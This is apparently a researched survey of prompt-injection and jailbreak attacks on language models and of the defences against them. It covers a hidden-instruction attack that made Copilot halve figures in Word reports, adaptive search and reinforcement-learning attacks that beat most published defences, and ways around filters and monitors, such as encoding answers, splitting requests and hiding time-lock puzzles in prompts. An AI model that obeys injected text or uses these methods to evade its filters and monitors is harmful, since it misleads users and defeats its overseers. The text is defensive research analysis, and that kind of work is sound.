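CaMeL also offers little protection when the harmful result is text. In July 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed such an attack on Copilot in Microsoft Word. A document contains instructions that are hidden from readers but that Copilot receives with the rest of the text. When someone uses the document as a source for a new one, Copilot may follow the instructions. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved the financial figures in a report and copied the instructions into it. The report could then affect the next document drafted from it, even after someone had deleted the original document.

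It does not spread by itself. Each further copy requires someone to use Copilot with an affected document, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. But the user does not have to choose that document, because Copilot can find it while searching the user's files for relevant material.

Måløy reported the attack on March 6, 2026. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes what followed. In early April Microsoft released a change that stopped the original wording, but a reworded version got through. On July 14 Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. By the next day Måløy had the attack working again, on the still newer GPT-5.6. He published his findings on July 28, 144 days after his report, but withheld the exact wording because the attack still worked. Willison (2026) wrote the following day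 that no mitigation covered the whole class of attacks.

Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated self-copying instructions in their mock email assistant in 2023, so this class of attack was also known. Another of their predictions came true in June 2026, when Måløy disclosed that a web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory that persisted into the user's later sessions. Microsoft fixed that flaw for all its customers.

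The Word attack is harder to fix. Måløy argues that a model has to read a text to judge whether it is an attack, and that by then the text is already influencing the judgement. A second model that checks the first has the same problem. A model therefore can't be certain to catch an attack, but some checks don't need a model. An ordinary program could compare the text a person can see with the text Copilot receives, and remove whatever the person can't see. It would miss visible instructions, such as ones on page 60 of a long report.

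With EchoLeak, Microsoft could also block the route by which data left the company. In the Word attack, the altered figures are in the document the user asked for, so Microsoft couldn't block that document without blocking the product. CaMeL's tags could mark the new document as derived from an untrusted source, but the quarantined model would still write the figures. Microsoft says it blocks malicious instructions at several points. It also advises customers to be careful with unfamiliar content and to review Copilot's output, which for the halved figures means checking them against the source.

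## Twelve defences retested by attackers who adapt

Microsoft's first fix for the Word attack stopped one wording but not the next. Many published defences for language models have a similar weakness, because their inventors tested them only on fixed lists of attacks. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked twelve such defences, ten aimed at prompt injection and two at jailbreaks, using methods tuned to each defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the inventors had reported rates near zero.

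### The AgentDojo test bed

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defences on AgentDojo, the set of tasks that researchers also used to measure CaMeL. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated workplaces in which an agent uses tools to handle invented emails, chats, bookings or bank accounts. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every goal from the same workplace gives

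40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 in a later version.

In one case, the user asks how many appointments they have today, and the attacker wants the agent to send a security code to an outside address. The attacker's text sits somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. An ordinary program then checks the simulated mailbox to see whether the code was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

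AgentDojo was not meant as a fixed test either. The paper warned that a defence that stops one particular attack is easy to build, and it invited others to add attacks designed for each new defence. But AgentDojo came with only a few generic attacks, and several inventors of defences relied on those. Such attacks can fail for trivial reasons. The standard one succeeded against GPT-4o in 46% of cases when it named neither the model nor the user, but in only about 23% when it got either name wrong.

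### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as versions of one loop:

1. Propose some candidate texts.
2. Score them by trying them on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the way of writing candidates, and start again.

The gradient version needs white-box access. It estimates which replacement tokens would make the attacker's desired answer more probable. These estimates are much less reliable for text than for images, because words can't be changed slightly the way pixels can. The researchers used this version against only one defence.

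In the reinforcement learning version, a language model writes an attack, receives the target's reply and a score, and revises the attack over five rounds. It runs 32 of these sessions for each case, and a training algorithm adjusts the attacking model's weights to favour the attacks that scored best.

The search version keeps a pool of past attempts without changing any weights. A language model reads some of these attempts with their results and writes new variants, and a second model rates each variant from 1 to 10. The ratings show which failed attempts came close, which a plain verdict of "failed" would not. The search may query the target up to 800 times per case. In the fourth version, people do all the steps.

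### Results for each family of defence

*Prompting* defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting puts markers around outside material and tells the model not to obey anything inside them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against these two defences, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% matches the result for a model that had also been trained to resist injections. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo's attacks already succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 21% against sandwiching, so the increase was smaller than the 1% and 95% figures suggest. The third prompting defence, RPO, adds text optimised to block known jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning attacks beat it 98% of the time and gradient-based attacks 96%.

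*Training* defences teach the model to resist examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against StruQ, another defence against injection, and against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. The successful texts often imitated developer instructions. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers, where adversarial training gave real protection only if the program generated new attacks throughout training.

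*Filter models* are detectors that check the main model's inputs or outputs. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks, and Model Armor is a commercial Google product. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, search succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard and in 90% to 94% against the other three.

*Secret checks* rely on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and treats a failure as a sign that the text contains an instruction. In its original tests, it reportedly missed almost no attacks. Attacks found by reinforcement learning got past it every time by redefining the user's task without disturbing the secret test. MELON runs the agent a second time, with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned.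 If both runs produce the same action, the outside text probably caused it. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, attacks found by search beat MELON in 76% of cases, even though the search used no information about the second run. The rate rose to 95% once the attacking model had a description of MELON and could write instructions that applied only during the real task.

The table shows the AgentDojo results for two agents. The attack figures come from 80 cases in three of the workplaces. The old attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini.

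| Defence | Tasks completed without attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Old attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
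| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences made models no more robust. That fits the results for Gemini, but Spotlighting cut the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The drop may be partly luck, because each figure comes from a single search and results vary considerably between runs.

The defences also increased the number of queries an attack needed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. The extra queries would hardly slow an automated attack, but sending 46 emails to a company using one of these defences could attract attention.

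### A contest with 500 people

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that the agent would come across while working. They could see its reasoning and actions, and whether their attack had succeeded. Shorter attacks earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep experimenting after their first success.

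People and the search program both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. These figures compare many people with a single run of the program. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. The contest is therefore good evidence that every scenario had a weakness, but weaker evidence that people are better attackers than programs.

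Most submissions failed. Fewer than one in 100 worked against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, for instance, but that defence still counts as beaten in the contest. The paper's appendix lists a success rate of 0.0% for three defended challenges. This may be because the contest had a stricter rule that also required the agent to finish the user's task.

### Detectors that miss attacks and block harmless text

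Like the EchoLeak email, many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages. They presented the attacker's goal as a routine step, such as a notification required by company policy, so a filter that caught them would also flag many genuine messages.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests detectors with a mildly worded instruction hidden in an ordinary document. On a scale from 0 to 1, Protect AI's detector rated the danger at 0.07, and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 rated it at 0.005 or less. Prompt Guard responded mainly to harmful content, which this instruction lacked. Surrounding the instruction with a coherent document lowered Protect AI's score, while surrounding it with meaningless filler of the same length raised the score.

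Some filters also raise many false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that Protect AI's detector flagged only 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo. An agent usually reads several outputs per task. If a filter has a false positive rate f and makes independent mistakes, the chance that it stops a harmless task with k outputs is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

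With f = 0.301 and three outputs, the filter is predicted to stop about 66% of tasks. The measured share was 69%. PIGuard, the filter that best withstood the search attack, would stop 60%. Prompt Guard 2 raised almost no false alarms, but in the study by Nasr and colleagues, PromptGuard hardly reduced the success of even the old attacks.

Accuracy can hide both kinds of failure. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) notes that fewer than 1% of submissions fully succeeded in LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack an email assistant. A program for spotting successful attacks could therefore be more than 99% accurate without flagging any submissions.

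Reading a model's activations instead of its input does not solve the problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four jailbreak detectors of this kind, each set to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. Their attacker had white-box access and minimised

(1 − λ) · L_jailbreak + λ · L_detector

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to comply, the second falls as the detector becomes less likely to flag the attack, and λ sets the balance between them. Carlini and Wagner had defeated image detectors in much the same way. The four detectors caught almost none of the attacks on the Vicuna model and between 0% and 28% of those on Llama 2.

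Zhang and colleagues then tested four detectors on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. One detector's false positive rate rose from 5% to 32%, and another's from 4% to 55%. They conclude that the same detectors miss too many adaptive attacks and flag too many harmless prompts. Their figures clearly support this for only one detector. The alarming words hardly affected two of the four, and the one that reached 55% was not in the adaptive test.

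Their own detector tracks how a prompt's activations move from layer to layer, relative to those of known examples. It caught 76% of adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, and wrongly flagged 2% of the prompts with alarming words. However, its inventors also designed the attacks against it, and both models are small and old.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) used a model's internal signals to decide which of its layers to skip. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks on a Llama model without safety training and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. At that rate, a service that received a million harmless requests would disrupt 60,000 of them.

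### Generous terms for the attacker

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take, so they gave attackers large budgets. The search program also received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. An attacker who subscribed to the same product could usually see whether an attack had worked, but not the score.

The researchers tested most defences alone. The main exception was the MetaSecAlign model, which they also combined with other defences. Adding PIGuard lowered the search attack's success rate from 96% to 64%, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73% to 38%. The study tested few combinations, so a better one might still withstand adaptive attacks. A later test with a different attacker supports the general pattern, though the attacks succeeded less often. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt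 Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on a small model succeeded up to 50% of the time against leading defences that had done well in static tests, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign.

A weak adaptive attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* sometimes recorded a lower success rate for its adaptive attack than for AgentDojo's standard one, but a real attacker could use whichever worked better.

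The twelve did not include defences such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads outside text. Nasr and colleagues left these out because the design of such defences would have blocked the attacks in most of the chosen cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for these defences and describes their resistance to strong adaptive attacks as still unknown.

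*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an adaptive attacker trying to extract planted secrets. The attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked each answer before delivery. Such a check can work well when the developer knows exactly what must not get out, but it would not help much against an injection that falsifies a summary.

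### How much comes from trying again

A static test gives the attacker one attempt per case, while the search attack had up to 800, so some of the difference in their results may come from repetition rather than adaptation. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) examined this on two small open models, giving an attacking model up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests.

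| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, static | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The self-reminder restates the model's safety duties after the user's message. The layered defence adds Spotlighting to the self-reminder and has the model review its own answer in a fresh context. With this defence, the models refused more harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones. Qwen refused 19.6% instead of 9.6%, and Llama refused 25.6% instead of 8.0%.

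Attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points, although the largest rise was for an undefended model. On Llama, the self-reminder and Spotlighting looked about equal in the static test, but Spotlighting was almost twice as easy to defeat in ten attempts.

Bayoumi and colleagues then hid Qwen's replies from the attacker on 100 of the requests. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded on 70 requests, compared with 72 when it could read the replies. Against the layered defence, it succeeded on 41, compared with 48 when it could read them. For this attacker, then, most of the gain came from trying again, but it was a small model and may have been poor at learning from its failures.

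Even so, the attempts were far from independent. If each had an independent 34% chance of success, the rate seen in the static test, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 1 − 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 98% of the time, but the measured rate was 74%. Some requests evidently failed in nearly every wording.

Newer and larger models show a similar gap at lower rates. Jain, Hartmann and Li tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model in *Adaptive Adversaries*. At most 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, but 8.3% to 19.0% succeeded within 15 rounds. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports tests from November 2026 in which the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% when the attacker had the full budget.

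### Whether research on these attacks is progressing

Researchers studying image classifiers had already learned to distrust static tests, and Nasr and colleagues think the field has forgotten the lesson. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim more broadly that work on attacking and defending language models is making no progress. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both papers, so the agreement between the papers is not independent confirmation.

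Rando and colleagues start from the problem of altered images, which has clear rules but remains unsolved after a decade. They argue that the corresponding problems for language models are worse in three ways.

Jailbreaks are harder to define. A jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful, but harm has no formal definition, and there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. It is also unclear which attacks are worth counting. For example, a user who gets a model to repeat a harmful sentence they supplied has learned nothing new.

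They are also harder to solve. Automatic methods are poor at finding the worst possible text, so developers mostly train models against attacks they already know. Proofs like those for image classifiers need a bound on the input.

Finally, they are harder to evaluate, because researchers often ask another language model whether an answer is harmful. That judge makes mistakes, and attackers can fool it. A defence whose filter resembles the judge may score almost perfectly and still miss the attacks that the judge misses. Nasr and colleagues had a related problem when their reinforcement learning attacker raised its score against StruQ by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. Companies also update their models without notice, so others often cannot repeat a test.

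The argument that success is hard to define is weaker for prompt injection. Rando and colleagues apply it there too, but they acknowledge that the attacker's goal is often clear and that AgentDojo can measure precisely whether an attack achieves it.

Rando and colleagues consider several opposing views. Some researchers think the problems only look harder because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating a real danger is useful even if its definition is vague. But for scientific understanding, they recommend studying narrow problems with clear rules, and they doubt that researchers who cannot solve those will solve the general problem.

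Others expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chatbot can refuse to explain how to build explosives whatever the context, while an image classifier must still recognise real cats. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split such a request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard to specify what the model must never say.

Newer models are also harder to attack, which many people regard as progress. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of average attacks but see little improvement in the worst case. The low rates that Jain and colleagues found for recent models suggest some improvement even against adaptive attackers, though the tests differ too much to compare directly. Rando and colleagues mostly explain why progress is difficult to measure, which does not show that there has been none.

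Many companies now surround a model with several safeguards and accept that each will sometimes fail. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users from harmful content, but object that such systems are often too complex and secretive for outsiders to test rigorously. They point to earlier cases in which preventing researchers from examining a system led to serious security breaches.

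## Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* are separate models that screen what users ask Claude and what Claude answers, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has let hundreds of outsiders attack them and has published the results. They are the strongest evidence so far that a detector can keep working when attackers adapt to it, though nearly all the figures come from Anthropic.

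In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on stopping *universal jailbreaks*, which are single methods that work on nearly every question in a subject. They reasoned that a trick that extracts only one answer is much less dangerous, because an untrained person who wants to make such a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

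### From written rules to trained filters

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language. In the version for chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. Developers turn the rules into filters in four steps:

1. A model without safety training writes many requests in every permitted and forbidden category, along with answers to them.
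2. Other programs vary these examples by translating them, rewording them or recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
3. The developers add harmless requests written by contractors, so that the filters learn what to leave alone.
4. They fine-tune one language model to judge requests and another to judge answers.

When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the rules and repeat the process without collecting examples by hand.

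Users see Claude's answer while it is still being written, so the second filter can't wait for the end. At every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Training minimises

λ · L_text + Σₜ L(y, p(harmful | first t tokens))

where y is the correct label for the whole answer. The sum penalises bad estimates at every position t. L_text measures how well the filter still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets how much that counts. In use, the answer stops as soon as the estimate passes a threshold.

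### A strict prototype and a usable version

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions. Another model graded each answer, which passed if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions.

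However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues built a second version with smaller models, adjusted thresholds and many more harmless examples, and limited it to chemical weapons. On automatically generated jailbreaks, the filters cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled, which could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filters also increased computation by 23.7%.

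So people attacked the strict prototype, while the usable version underwent only a static test. That test included kinds of attack left out of training, but the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked good in static tests.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. Entrants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the research, reports that the filters held for five days. On the last two days, four entrants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal and another to be borderline universal.

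The page lists 339 participants, about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats. But according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the 339 are only the people who got past the first question. Hundreds of people therefore got at least one answer past the filters, and four got all eight. This fits the idea that a universal jailbreak is much harder to find than one that works on a single question.

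The four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Even people who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours for the eighth. Unlike a criminal, they learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, and they faced filters that Anthropic left unchanged all week. But a state weapons programme would have more than a week and could offer more than the top prize of $20,000. Anthropic also used larger filters in the challenge than it planned to use in its products, and allowed them more false positives.

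Anthropic argues that successful jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. Across the eight questions, jailbroken answers scored on average about 69% as high as an unprotected model's. Most of that gap may come from the contest's rules, since entrants moved on as soon as they passed. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unprotected model's.

### Why this task is easier than most

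The subject of a request about weapons is itself a warning sign, whereas an email that hijacks an AI office assistant may contain only ordinary office language. Few people have a legitimate need for details about weapons, and Anthropic can exempt those who do after checking who they are. Because the filters cover a narrow range of subjects, most users have no reason to look for a way around them. The filters mainly hinder scientists. One version flagged 17.9% of a set of hard but harmless biology questions.

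The attacker also has to succeed many times. Anthropic expects that building a weapon would take an untrained person dozens of questions over weeks or months. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the effect with a process of N steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the best rate any participant achieved. If the steps are independent and a partial answer is worthless, the chance of getting through all of them is

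0.6ᴺ

This is about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. Both assumptions favour the defender, because a method that gets past the filters on one question will often work on similar ones, and an attacker who fails can try again.

An attacker needs weeks, which gives slower defences time to work. Anthropic uses more powerful filters to re-examine conversations afterwards. It also pays up to $26,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak, and its contractors search forums and black markets for others. It can investigate users who keep setting off the filters and ban their accounts, as it did with companies that were copying its models. The 339 people in the challenge averaged nearly 900 chats each, and a customer who did the same would stand out. Attackers can buy new accounts, as the copying campaigns showed, but that costs money and leaves traces.

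The last advantage is that the filters can be repaired quickly. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the earlier attacks on its prototype by date, had a model write variations on the first half, and retrained the filters on them. The attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, while the false positive rate on the biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. This was another static test, because the people who wrote the second half of the prompts had never faced the retrained filter. Training a new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, though putting it into use could take days. Anthropic forecast that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five to ten, but had not measured this.

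### Reading Claude's activations on live traffic

The first filters left a gap because one read only the request and the other read only the answer. An attacker could scatter harmless-looking pieces of a forbidden question through a long document, or have Claude answer in code words that made sense only to someone who had read the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed this gap with a single filter that reads the request and answer together. That filter needed 50% more compute, so they looked for a first check that used little compute and could clear most of the traffic.

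Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, the same kind of tool researchers use to recognise backdoored models. At each token, the probe turns Claude's activations at every layer into a score and converts the score into a probability. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, they estimate that a probe needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter. They average the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not raise an alarm.

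If the average passes a threshold, a separate filter reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, from before their conversion into probabilities:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_filter

The combination works better than either part alone because the two parts make different errors. The probe can have a high false positive rate because a false positive at that stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

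The table compares four versions. A "serious bypass" is a method that answered more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious bypasses found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One filter for both sides | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
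| Probe, then probe and filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest gain is the saving in computation. Anthropic says the final system uses about 1% as much computation as the model itself. It also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, but that compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when measured against the first-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for their own comparison, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The two middle systems in the table refused slightly less than the final one.

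A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. Suppose that 100 of the million requests are attacks and the system stops 95 of them. The other 405 refusals, about four in five, are then refusals of harmless requests. This many false alarms would be a heavy burden if people had to read each one, but here each false alarm means that one customer doesn't get one answer.

The evidence that the last system is harder to break is weaker. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one serious bypass, which took 30 hours, but none that answered all eight questions. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious bypasses on average, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The prizes and questions also changed between some of the tests. Bounty participants can also miss jailbreaks. They found no universal jailbreak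 for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate Claude's activations than its answers. This is plausible when the attackers are customers, who can't see the activations. But attackers with white-box access to one small open model got past four other activation-based detectors nearly every time, so the advantage probably depends on keeping Claude's weights secret.

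In June 2026, Anthropic added another layer, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026). After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, with a false positive rate of 1%, these assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger filter flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The comparison doesn't count harm that both missed, and an attack that distorts Claude's judgement during the conversation might also distort its assessment. A 1% false positive rate would be too high for automatic refusals, but each assessment includes a priority score, so reviewers can start with the worst cases. The method has already exposed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

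### How long experts need to find a bypass

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the safeguards of several companies and published its results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. According to the technology news site UKTN (2025), the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. Computer Weekly reports that this happened over several generations of models.

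This is valuable because it doesn't come from a company that sells a model. It can't be compared directly with the 33 hours in Anthropic's challenge, since the testers, questions and pass marks differed. The institute also found that protection varied between companies and that every system it tested could be bypassed. Testers have kept finding gaps in Anthropic's filters too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company's own automated attacker was at least as good at finding these gaps as all its bounty participants combined.

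Several hours is a modest obstacle for a determined group. The attacker spends that time only once and can then share or sell the method, although the challenge showed that each new question may take further work. The measurement is also little help in estimating how quickly a company would notice and close the bypass.

### What the impossibility proofs leave open

Theorists have argued since 2023 that safety training and filters must fail against some attacks. Their results rest on different assumptions, but all are consistent with testers' finding that filters can delay attackers for hours.

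Wolf (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, deals with training. This is the result that NIST cites, that any behaviour a model has some chance of showing can be brought out by a suitable prompt. The argument treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, a well-behaved one and a badly behaved one with a tiny share α. A prompt s shifts the balance between them as evidence would:

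odds of bad behaviour = α / (1 − α) × P_bad(s) / P_good(s)

If α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely to come from the bad source, six such sentences make the odds about even, and a seventh raises the probability of bad behaviour to about 91%. The proof assumes that the behaviour still has some probability after training and that text from the two sources differs enough for a prompt to favour one of them. It does not rule out removing the behaviour completely or limiting the length of prompts. It also does not cover a separate filter, which can block an answer that the model would otherwise give.

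Glukhov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, study filters that classify answers by their meaning. They assume a model that can follow instructions to encode its answer so that the user can decode it. The same text may then be harmful or harmless depending on the key, and a filter without the key cannot distinguish the two cases. If the answer is a computer program, the problem can be undecidable, meaning no procedure can classify every program correctly.

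A filter can still block anything it cannot read, or allow only answers in an approved form. A filter that checks the whole conversation may also find the key to the encoding there. Encoding also makes the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, and Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

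Glukhov and colleagues also argue that an attacker can ask several permitted questions and combine the answers into something forbidden, even though no single exchange deserves a refusal. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to help much, because it trains its filters to block such attempts. The attacker also has to know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, and the people Anthropic is most worried about lack that expertise. The filters offer less protection against someone who has it.

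Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that are weaker than the model they guard. This describes Anthropic's separate filters, which are smaller than the models they protect. The main proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a message that anyone can lock quickly but that takes a set amount of computation to open. In the standard version, opening it means squaring a number t times in a row and keeping only the remainder after division by N:

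x → x² → x⁴ → … → x^(2ᵗ) (mod N)

N is the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can use a shortcut, but everyone else is believed to need all t steps.

The attacker locks a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which takes t steps to solve, and hides the puzzle in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model that can run for t steps recovers the request and follows it. A much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one if time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers think and ordinary prompts vary enough to hide the puzzle.

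The theorem proves that such a model exists, but Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that Claude would recover a request hidden in this way. It also covers only filters on prompts, so a filter on answers could still block the result if the harm were recognisable. Ball and colleagues have a separate proof for filters on answers, which holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. That proof assumes that harm is hard to recognise, as it might be in a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are easier to judge, which is another benefit of Anthropic's narrow choice of subject.

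Ball and colleagues conclude that safety needs access to the model's internals. Their theorems do not cover probes that read activations while the model runs, so they neither rule out such probes nor show that they would work. Anthropic also now runs production monitors that come from its interpretability research, the study of what a model's internal activity means. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that these were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their task is harder than that of the weapons probe, which is trained on many labelled examples of one subject, because Lindsey's team is trying to detect the model's own misbehaviour when the model never puts it into words. Such monitors are increasingly needed because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a text filter to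 catch.

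## Coding agents and automated attackers in 2026

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex carry out tasks for programmers. Given a task such as fixing a bug, the agent reads files and web pages, edits code and runs commands until it has finished. If its safeguards fail, it may delete files or send out passwords, whereas a failure in a weapons filter gives one user one dangerous answer.

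Much of what a coding agent reads was written by strangers, such as the documentation for an open-source package or a bug report that anyone could have filed. Any of this text may contain an indirect prompt injection. The agent may then take hundreds of actions without review, so the damage can be complete before anyone checks.

The usual safeguard was to ask the user before each risky command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. This suggests that they read plans but approve commands without reading them, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had set rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

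### How auto mode replaces the user's approval

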